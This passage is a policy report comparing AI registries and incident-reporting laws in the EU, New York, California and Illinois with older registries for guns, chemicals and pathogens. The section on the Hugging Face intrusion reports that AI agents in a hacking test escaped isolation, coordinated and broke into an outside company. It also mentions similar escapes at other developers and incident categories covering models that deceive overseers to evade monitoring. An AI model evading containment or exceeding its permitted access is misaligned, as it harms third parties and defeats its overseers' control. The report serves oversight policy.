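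## The European Union's notification duty and public database

The European Union's AI Act contains two registration schemes. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which must publish a list of those models. Companies that offer AI for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applications, must enter each product in a public database. The first scheme has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The second will have little effect before December 2027.

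### The 10^25 threshold

The notification duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most advanced models, whose dangers could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure. The hypothetical twenty thousand chips would take 58 days to reach the US threshold but only about six to pass the European one.

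The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model of this size cost tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies developed such models. Training becomes cheaper as chips improve, so a fixed threshold will cover more companies over time, including some that are far from the frontier. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

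The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of the rule, gives a developer two weeks to notify, starting from the day the model passes the threshold or the day it becomes known that it will, whichever is earlier. The Act's preamble, reproduced by the German firm DATUREX, explains that developers must set aside computing capacity long before they use it, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. If the two weeks ran only from the day of crossing, the large cluster of hypothetical chips could more than triple the model's training compute before the notice was due.

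The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 does not require test results or known dangers, so officials could learn from a notice that a powerful model exists without learning what it can do. They can ask for technical documents separately.

The duty falls on "providers". The Act's definition of a provider refers to putting a model on the market, so it is debatable whether the duty covers a model that its developer uses only in-house.

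### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. It might say, for example, that an inefficient training run used a lot of compute but produced a mediocre model. The classification stands unless the developer persuades the Commission.

The Commission can also add models to the group, including those that developers failed to notify it about and those with dangerous abilities despite less training compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria include how autonomously a model can act and whether it can use tools. Developers can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only with new reasons, and must wait another six months if the Commission turns them down.

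The Commission could use designation to catch efficient or specialised models that a compute threshold misses, but it does not seem to have treated this as urgent. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported on an internal document that postponed further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can still use the criteria already in the Act, but developers have less guidance on how it will apply them.

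Article 52 does not require developers to wait for a reply before releasing a model, so notification is not a licence. However, it has more consequences than a registry entry alone, because developers of the models it covers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that want to avoid these duties have a reason to stay below the threshold or undercount their compute.

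### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models to test them and order developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

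The AI Office quickly used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on August 24, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

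In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had recently happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The incidents had already made headlines worldwide, so the Commission did not need a registry to learn of them. Its legal powers over the two developers were more useful, because they let it ask for details that the headlines left out.

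The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Its July 30 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), did not mention the list or say how many models developers had notified the Commission about. The additional questions suggest that the AI Office had at least a working list. Without a published list, a business customer cannot check whether a developer has notified the Commission about a model, and outsiders cannot point out missing models.

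### Who can check a developer's compute

The AI Office relies on developers to count their own compute. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures.

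The Commission has opened three channels that might help it check what developers report. Anyone can file a complaint about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, companies that build products on someone else's model can report its developer, and employees can report violations confidentially. Customers may notice missing documents, but they rarely know how much compute a developer used. Employees are much more likely to know, so the whistleblower channel comes closest to a cross-check, although it depends on someone being willing to take the risk of reporting.

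The AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That looks like enough staff to handle a few dozen developers, a small number compared with the 37,000 sites the US chemical security programme had to handle.

### What goes into the public database

The database covers AI systems (finished products, not the models inside them) in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a "high-risk" system in one of these areas must register itself and the system before selling it or putting it into service. Public authorities that use such a system must also register their use. According to the European Commission's *Article 49*, systems for critical infrastructure, such as power supply, go into national registers instead.

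The European Commission's *Annex VIII* sets out what each entry must contain. Every entry also includes contact details.

| Type of entry | Main information required |
|---|---|
| High-risk system | Name, purpose, outline of its data and how it works, status, safety certificate if it has one, countries where it is available, declaration that it meets the rules, instructions for use |
| High-risk system for policing, migration or border control | Name, purpose, status, countries where it is available |
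| System that the provider has judged not high-risk | Name, purpose, legal exception relied on, status |
| Public authority's use of a high-risk system | Link to the provider's entry, summaries of the assessments of its effects on people's rights and personal data |

The European Commission's *Article 71* requires that the public can easily search most of the database and that computers can read it. Researchers would not have to copy entries out of documents by hand, as they had to in China.

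Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national supervisors can see. Registrants give less detail there than in the public section, although legislators often justify secrecy by saying that registrants will tell officials more if the public cannot read it. Police and migration authorities don't have to submit summaries of their impact assessments, and providers leave out the outline of the data and how the system works. Supervisors can ask for these separately, but from the registry alone they would mostly learn that a system exists, which would not help them decide which police system to look at first.

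A provider that fails to register a high-risk system faces the same maximum fine as a model developer, but national authorities decide the amount. EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI*. Each member country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so authorities in some countries could face no penalty for failing to register their uses of these systems.

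### What the 2026 law delayed

Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The European Parliament approved an amended version in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The amended version became law in July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (2026), whose preamble also cites delays in setting up national authorities.

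The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the delay formally covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and the duty to register is in the fifth. But the first section contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so providers will probably not have to register anything until those rules apply. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement and legacy system grace period* also gives December 2027 as the start of the duty to document why a system is not high-risk.

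The rules exempt systems already on the market by then unless their providers significantly change those systems, although systems made for public authorities must comply by 2030. The database could therefore start with few of the systems Europeans already deal with. The first US pathogen rules similarly did not cover samples already in laboratory freezers.

In August 2026 the front page of the database's website, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, was labelled "POC", which usually stands for "proof of concept". The Commission promised "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" on the page, but it displayed no entries. Providers did not yet have to use the database, so its quality will be easier to judge in 2028.

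### Systems that a provider has judged not high-risk

An AI system used in a sensitive area is not always high-risk. Before selling its system, a provider can decide for itself that an exception applies, for instance because the system only does a narrow routine task or prepares material for a person to assess. The Act still requires the provider to register the system.

The Commission proposed removing this duty to reduce paperwork. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the EU's data protection authorities objected because this would undermine accountability and public trust. Parliament and the national governments kept the duty but shortened the form, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers no longer have to give a short summary of their reasons or list the countries where the system was available, both of which were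 required in the old form, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

Some products that providers call low-risk really are trivial, such as software that sorts incoming letters by subject, and registering them all would cost money and bury the important entries. However, providers have an incentive to call their products low-risk because doing so exempts them from almost all the other duties. Without an entry, officials could not tell a provider that had relied on an exception from one that had never heard of the rules. US car companies created the same ambiguity when they stopped filing reports for months without crashes.

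The shorter form preserves part of the benefit. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and claims that it only prepares material for a recruiter. Anyone can see from the entry that the company relies on that exception, and a trade union or journalist who knows that recruiters reject the lowest-ranked applicants unread can complain. The entry doesn't include the company's reasoning. The company must still write it down and show it to officials on request, but officials have to know which of many entries to question.

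### How complete Europe's earlier public registers were

National registers of government algorithms give some idea of how well public authorities will fill in the EU database. The Netherlands opened one in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations used or were developing 433 AI systems, and that only 5 per cent of these were on the register. No law required organisations to register them, and some were still experiments, so the figure reflects voluntary registration more than rule-breaking.

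The British government made its register compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 it contained 33 records, according to a March 2025 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Its coverage is unknown because nobody had a full list of the tools that belonged on it, but 33 is very few for an entire central government. Both registers may have grown considerably since then, but entries can go out of date, as the one for the British police's domestic abuse tool did.

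The EU database has a firmer legal basis than the Dutch register, and supervisors will have another source to compare it with. From December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and send the results to a national supervisor. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft form for this until January 15, 2027, according to Uuk. If supervisors match these assessments against the database, they can find authorities that registered but filed no assessment, or the reverse, but not those that did neither.

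## From US federal reporting to New York's registry of developers

The United States had a compulsory reporting scheme for frontier models nearly two years before Europe did, but it lasted less than fifteen months. States have since taken over. New York opened a registry of frontier developers on November 10, 2026, and the largest companies have until January 1, 2027 to register.

### The federal duty of 2023

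In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. He relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training activities, who owned the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations.

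The order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its location and computing power. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. The government could have checked the list of models against the list of clusters.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports routine. It would have required companies to report every quarter any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months, and then to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

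The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how complete they were or whether officials used them. The AI reporting duty was also easy to abolish because Congress had never voted on it. A new president was able to end it with a signature, whereas the chemical security programme ended because Congress failed to renew it.

### What New York requires developers to file

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

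The registry, in section 1428, covers "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the New York State Senate, these developers must keep a disclosure statement on file that gives every name the company does business under, its main address and the address of each office in the state. The statement must also name three contacts for officials.

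The statement must also identify the company's owners. A private company must list everyone who holds 5 per cent or more, or has done so in the past five years. A company that is listed on the stock market, or has a listed parent, must name only those who hold at least 50 per cent, and few listed companies have such an owner. Officials lose little information this way, because US securities law already makes people disclose holdings above 5 per cent in listed companies. New York may learn details about the ownership of private companies that are not public anywhere else.

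Developers must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if a model changes hands or the information changes materially. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details. The Act does not specify whether the owners' names will appear on the list.

The office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It decides what information the registration form requires but cannot refuse a company on the merits, so the scheme is a registration, not a licence. The office gained its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will test advanced models and help the office review companies' safety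 plans, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

By mid-November, the state had not named any registered company, according to the blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

### The price of not filing

After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is 0.07 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a registrant.

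Registrants share the cost of running the office, and there will be few of them. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally (both numbers are invented), each would pay $1 million, far more than the fine for not registering. The Act lets the office recover unpaid shares on top of the fine, so a company saves nothing by not registering.

The attorney general can seek larger penalties in court, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These apply if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risks, does not report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The disclosure statement is arguably one of the required documents, so a company that refused to register might face both kinds of penalty. Even $3 million is only about two days' revenue for the smallest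 registrant. The original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

These fines probably won't determine whether developers file. The form asks for names and addresses and takes an afternoon to complete, and everyone in the industry knows which companies might have to file. A New York bank might also hesitate to buy from a supplier that is missing from the state's list. The fines matter more for duties that are expensive or embarrassing to fulfil. In November the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the Act and began hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state would not tell reporters what it would do about companies that fail to register.

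### What the list leaves out

New York's registry has no entries for individual models, so it does not show how many models a developer has, how much compute each one took or what each can do.

Some of this information exists elsewhere. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments. Developers post these reports on their own websites instead of sending them to the office, so comparing developers means collecting the reports one by one. Models that a company uses only in-house need no report, but the office receives a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of their catastrophic risk. These summaries are the office's best source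 on unreleased models, though the Act does not require them to list the models.

The amendments also removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. A distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability while needing a small fraction of the compute. The original Act treated some distilled models as frontier models. The amended definition is based only on a model's own training compute, so a distilled model trained from scratch can fall below the 10^26 threshold. A registered developer that makes such a model stays on the list but does not have to file a release report or incident reports for it. Another company that trains one on a frontier model's answers may have no duties at all.

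A second change affects new companies. The law as first enacted identified large developers by their spending on compute, but legislators had agreed to use revenue instead (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could therefore train a model as powerful as any of its rivals' without appearing on the list.

The office might fill some of these gaps itself, because the Act gives it broad power to write rules, including new reporting requirements. California's agency does not have this power.

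### Seventy-two hours, and out of public view

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A report to the office gives the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved in-house use of a model.

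Smaller developers have this duty in name only, because the attorney general can penalize only large ones. As with car crash reporting, a developer that monitors poorly has less to report.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. The office must review what developers send, but it can choose whether to review what the public sends. Unlike California's Act, New York's does not protect employees who report their own company.

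New York's public list of companies has little in it, and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. From 2028 the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents. Because there are so few developers, officials may have to leave out a good deal to keep the companies anonymous.

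### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face intrusion

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. A U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same four types of event but omits an important condition from two of them.

| Event | The three state laws | The House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Reportable if it leads to death or bodily injury | Reportable |
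| A developer loses control of a frontier model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Reportable if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |

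*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents in July 2026. Most were copies of a research model it had never released, and it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, got access to the internet together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

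Most people would call the July attack a loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt, so the second row of the table does not apply in the states. Their laws treat an autonomous cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause mass casualties or over a billion dollars of damage, and the July attack did neither.

The remaining possibility is that the episode counts as deception. The exception for deliberate tests probably does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not whether the agents would evade OpenAI's own controls. However, it is debatable whether using an unexpected channel counts as deceiving the developer. A company would also have to decide for itself whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is debatable too.

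California said the intrusion did not meet its reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The intrusion very likely would not have been reportable under New York's law either. But it was reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future intrusions may not be, according to Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

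The public learned about the intrusion because OpenAI disclosed it, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The victim could also have made the attack public. But if a developer's agents escaped their test environment without harming any outsider, the developer could stay silent without breaking any reporting rule.

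In August OpenAI asked California to extend its law, which the company had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but probably not a model tampering with its own developer's systems, though such tampering is also a warning sign.

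A narrow definition makes some sense, because frontier developers run huge numbers of tests, models often misbehave in them, and a small office could not read a report on every failure. But under the current wording, a registry of critical safety incidents will probably stay empty for years, whether developers are careful or lucky. Officials who want early warning need reports of failures that hurt nobody, just as aviation regulators want reports of near misses. The House bill's wording would give them some of these without requiring a report of every odd result.

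California did act against OpenAI by other means. Its attorney general opened an investigation and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the intrusion, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

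### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first and was the model for the New York and Illinois laws. Illinois's SB 315 was signed in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares it with the earlier laws. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations and the $500 million revenue floor.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
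|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Registry of large developers | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

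Illinois's registry nearly copies New York's, including the $1,000 daily fine. Its main addition is a yearly audit, in which an outside expert with no financial stake in the developer checks whether the company follows its own safety framework. The company must publish a redacted version of the findings. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the result. Officials in California and New York will not have this kind of independent check, though New York's would if the state passes a proposed second version of its Act. That version would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit companies' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

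### Early evidence from California

California's law has applied since January 2026, so it offers the only record so far of how US developers behave under rules like these. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

In the framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to rate every new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. The company had released GPT-5.6 in preview, then the full GPT-5.6, then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing ratings for any of them.

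OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older in-house policy, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this policy does not assess loss of control. The Midas Project is a campaign group, and no court or regulator has ruled on its allegation, but anyone can check it by comparing OpenAI's framework with the documents it published for each model.

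An outside group could find this gap because the law made OpenAI publish its promises. A list of developers' names and addresses would not have helped. The case could also encourage other companies to make vaguer promises, since it is harder to show that a developer has broken those.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists choices California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail frameworks need and how to sort incident reports by urgency. California has no registry, so it has no official list of the companies that must produce a framework. New York's officials will have such a list, and Californians will be able to use it too because the two states use the same thresholds.

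### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has not replaced the scheme it dropped in January 2025. On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These auditors would start a year before Illinois's, but a company could back out without breaking the law.

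The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would impose binding duties. It has a wider definition of incidents and would identify large developers partly by spending. A company would qualify if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This test would cover many start-ups that New York's revenue floor leaves out. Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the very largest developers. However, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not adjust it for methods that produce dangerous models with less compute.

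A separate bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would make developers keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their systems.

The administration also set up a task force, through a December 2025 executive order, to challenge state laws that conflict with its policy of minimal regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the New York and California laws to be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation. If a court struck down section 1428 or Congress preempted it, New York would lose its registry as abruptly as the Commerce Department lost its reports.

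### Sharing reports between states

If an incident meets the shared definition, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within three days and to California within 15 days. Officials in the other 47 states would learn of it only if someone chose to tell them, although their residents use the same models.

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators use. The Act already allows New York's office to pass incident reports and summaries of in-house risks to other government bodies. Sharing would be especially useful for models that companies use only internally, since residents of other states have no other way to learn of the danger.

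The exemption from New York's public records law would not apply to agencies elsewhere, so a report sent to a state with broader disclosure rules might become public unless that state had its own exemption. A shared platform would also give intruders one place to look for developers' security failures, as the chemical security system did for chemical facilities. Under the present definition of an incident, though, agencies may have very little to share.

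## What the nine cases have in common and where they differ

In this table, "not measured" means that nobody appears to have evaluated the point. It does not mean that an evaluation found nothing.

| Registry | Who sees the entries | How officials check them | Penalty for not registering | Coverage | Accuracy | Effect on harm | Chilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offenders (US states) | The public; at first only police | Registrants report; officers visit homes in Washington State | Prosecution | California had lost track of 44% in 2003, Washington State of 10% | In five states, 43% of those listed were in prison, dead or elsewhere | About 11–13% fewer first offences after publication; no clear effect on reoffending | Registrants lose jobs and homes; the registry's share not measured |
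| Guns (Canada, New Zealand, US states) | Police and other officials | Volunteers in Canada, sometimes by telephone | Prosecution | 63–88% in Canada; mostly under half in US states | Wrong make on 12% of the Canadian entries checked | Disputed; no study isolates the registry | Not measured |
| Toxic releases (US) | The public | EPA reviews the figures and audits a few | Fines | About two-thirds of plants in the first years | Air monitors contradicted some reports | Reported releases fell 65% in 20 years; the registry's share not measured | Not measured |
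| Chemical security (US, to 2023) | Officials only | Matching with other lists; inspections of high-risk sites | Fines or closure | Not measured | At least 44% of sites with toxic chemicals gave a wrong distance | Not measured | Not measured |
| Pathogens (US) | Officials only | Inspection before and after registration | Loss of access; prosecution | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Some scientists left the field; how many not measured |
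| Vehicle crashes (US) | Officials; the public sees most details | Comparison with complaints and other evidence | Up to $27,874 a day | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| AI services (China) | Officials; the public sees very little | Tests before launch | Fines, removal | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Launches wait two to five months; abandoned services not measured |
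| AI models and systems (EU) | Officials; the public will see most of the database | Officials can demand documents and test models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Frontier developers (US federal duty, then New York) | Officials; New York will publish names | No independent check in New York | $1,000 a day in New York | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

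Nobody has measured an effect on harm in six of the nine cases, so for most of the registries success can only mean that the list is complete and correct and that officials use it. This is a weaker test, because a registry could pass it without reducing harm.

### Who can read the entries

Sex offender registries offer the only direct comparison of confidential and public entries. Prescott and Rockoff concluded that confidential registration reduced reoffending and that public registration deterred people who were not yet registered. The reoffending estimate comes from one study and is probably too large.

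The best evidence for publication comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, where the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions most. Large water suppliers also cut their violations after they had to write to their customers. In both cases readers could act on the information, by selling shares or complaining to a supplier. Readers of China's algorithm registry, or of crash reports with the account of the crash blacked out, can do much less.

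The cases give little support to the argument, often made for confidentiality, that registrants tell officials more in private. Chemical sites filed in confidence and still got a key number wrong about half the time, and police forces will put less information into the confidential section of the EU database than other registrants put into the public section.

Confidential data can also fail to reach people who need it. Occupational Health & Safety's *Responders Need More Data on CFATS Facilities' Inventories* (2018) describes an audit of 15 local emergency planning committees, made up of first responders, whose areas contained 373 high-risk chemical sites. Thirteen had no access to the registry's data in the government's secure portal. The portal was meant for sharing data, so the problem was less secrecy than the failure to give the committees logins.

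The case for a secure database rests on one incident, the 2024 intrusion into the chemical security system, and investigators found no sign that the intruder copied anything. The pathogen registry would be at least as attractive a target, since it holds the location of each laboratory, its strains and the names of its approved staff. The description of the system as "highly secure" comes from its operator, the Federal Select Agent Program. Nobody has studied whether registrants disclose less after a breach, so the argument for security is mostly common sense.

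### Comparing the list with another source

Cross-checks have found missing entries wherever officials have tried them, but the proportion of suspected omissions that prove real varies widely. About 30 per cent of the chemical sites that DHS wrote to in 2013 turned out to owe it a report. EPA compared its toxic release inventory for 2011 to 2015 with its list of sites that must plan for chemical accidents. Only 4 per cent of the plants it flagged had failed to file, according to the agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2017).

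Plants may have become much better at reporting since the first years, when about a third failed to report. But a plant that already sends EPA one kind of report probably knows about the other, so this search was unlikely to find plants that EPA had never heard of. The 4 per cent is also a share of suspects, so it cannot be used to estimate coverage. It does show that EPA had to look into about 25 plants for each missing one, compared with about three for DHS.

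A site that fails to file still has to buy its chemicals from someone, so the more useful second list may be one kept for commercial reasons. GAO reported in 2015 that, after the match with EPA's data, DHS hired a contractor to test whether supply-chain data could reveal sites that had not filed.

Inaccurate entries, too, came to light when somebody compared them with outside evidence or redid the calculations. Air monitor readings cast doubt on reported lead emissions, and GAO found the wrong distances by recalculating them. Anderson (2019) told a Senate committee that DHS then carried out GAO's recommendations on the problem. Canada's firearms centre made no such comparison and did not know how many of its records were wrong, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *New management has fixed some inherited problems but serious issues remain* (2006).

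All this is evidence that cross-checks improve lists. Nobody has shown that a cross-check reduced the harm a list was meant to prevent.

### Officials who act on the entries

Officials acted on the registry in most of the cases that look like successes. This pattern is partly a matter of definition, because people tend to call a registry a failure when officials ignore it.

Washington State sent officers to registrants' homes and lost track of far fewer of them than California did. Avride recalled its self-driving cars within four months of an investigation that crash reports probably helped to start. By contrast, Canadian officials lost track of most of the guns whose registration they revoked, and chemical sites' security plans went unread for years. These are comparisons of single episodes, and no study has tested the effect of changing the number of staff.

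A registry's activity also doesn't show whether it is effective. Canada's firearms centre told Parliament that it processed properly completed registrations within 30 days. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found that 45 per cent of them took longer in 2003–04, and that the centre reported activities such as issuing licences and registering guns without showing how they reduced deaths or injuries.

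Even the pathogen programme, which has the most thorough inspections of the nine, is slow to approve some applications. Of the seven new registrations it approved in 2024, six were for applications from earlier years, including one from 2019.

### Whether the penalty matters

High legal penalties have not been associated with high coverage. Gun owners in Connecticut and New York risked prosecution if they did not register, but most apparently did not. DHS could heavily fine sites that defied its orders, but it got more than a thousand to file by sending a letter.

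A person deciding whether to comply presumably weighs the penalty against the chance of paying it. A fine of $750,000 with a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught costs $750 on average, while a fine of $10,000 with an even chance costs $5,000. If registrants think roughly this way, spending money on finding those who don't comply improves compliance more than raising the fine. But a higher chance of being caught doesn't deter registrants who have never heard of the rule, and lack of awareness seems to have been the main problem among Minnesota's chemical plants.

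The best evidence for large penalties comes from Cruise, because losing its California permits hurt it far more than its fines did. But Cruise is one company, and its permits came from a licensing scheme, not a registry. No study compares otherwise similar registries with different penalties.

### Known registrants and numerical thresholds

Coverage seems to depend heavily on whether officials know who should be on the list. They already had the names of sex offenders and of the companies that must report crashes, but not of gun owners, and coverage was worst for guns.

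The chemical security programme falls in between. DHS received about 88 per cent of its filings in the first three years, but another 2,459 sites filed for the first time between 2013 and early 2015, some of them probably because they had only recently acquired the chemicals. Officials believed they had found most sites, but GAO pointed out that nobody knew how many were missing.

Even companies known to officials can file late or leave out information, as Tesla and Cruise did. A short list of known companies helps officials notice a missing entry but not a false one.

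A numerical threshold keeps a registry short and makes it clear who must register. The main evidence against thresholds is Bennear's study of plants that dropped below the reporting threshold for toxic chemicals. This is a single study of one state, and its estimate is an upper limit. Nobody has measured whether AI developers limit training to stay below a compute threshold.

If a rule has no numerical threshold, developers can't avoid filing by staying just below one, but they also can't tell from the text whether they have to file. China's rules, for example, apply to services that could influence public opinion, a phrase so loose that in practice officials apply it to every AI service open to the public.

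### Registration as a condition of doing business

Canadians registered new guns more reliably than old ones, because a shop could withhold a new gun until it was registered. Some Chinese app stores ask for a filing number before they list an AI app. American laboratories need approval for each transfer of a listed pathogen, and officials approved 231 transfers in 2024. These cases suggest that sellers and app stores can get people to register more cheaply than the police can, although nobody has measured by how much.

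Sellers can also catch people when no registry exists. Larry Wayne Harris, who ordered plague bacteria by post, phoned the supplier to complain that his vials were late. Staff became suspicious when he described his planned experiments, and they alerted federal health officials. Police later found the three vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car, according to Morse. The supplier had already posted the bacteria when its staff became suspicious, so the outcome depended as much on luck as on vigilance.

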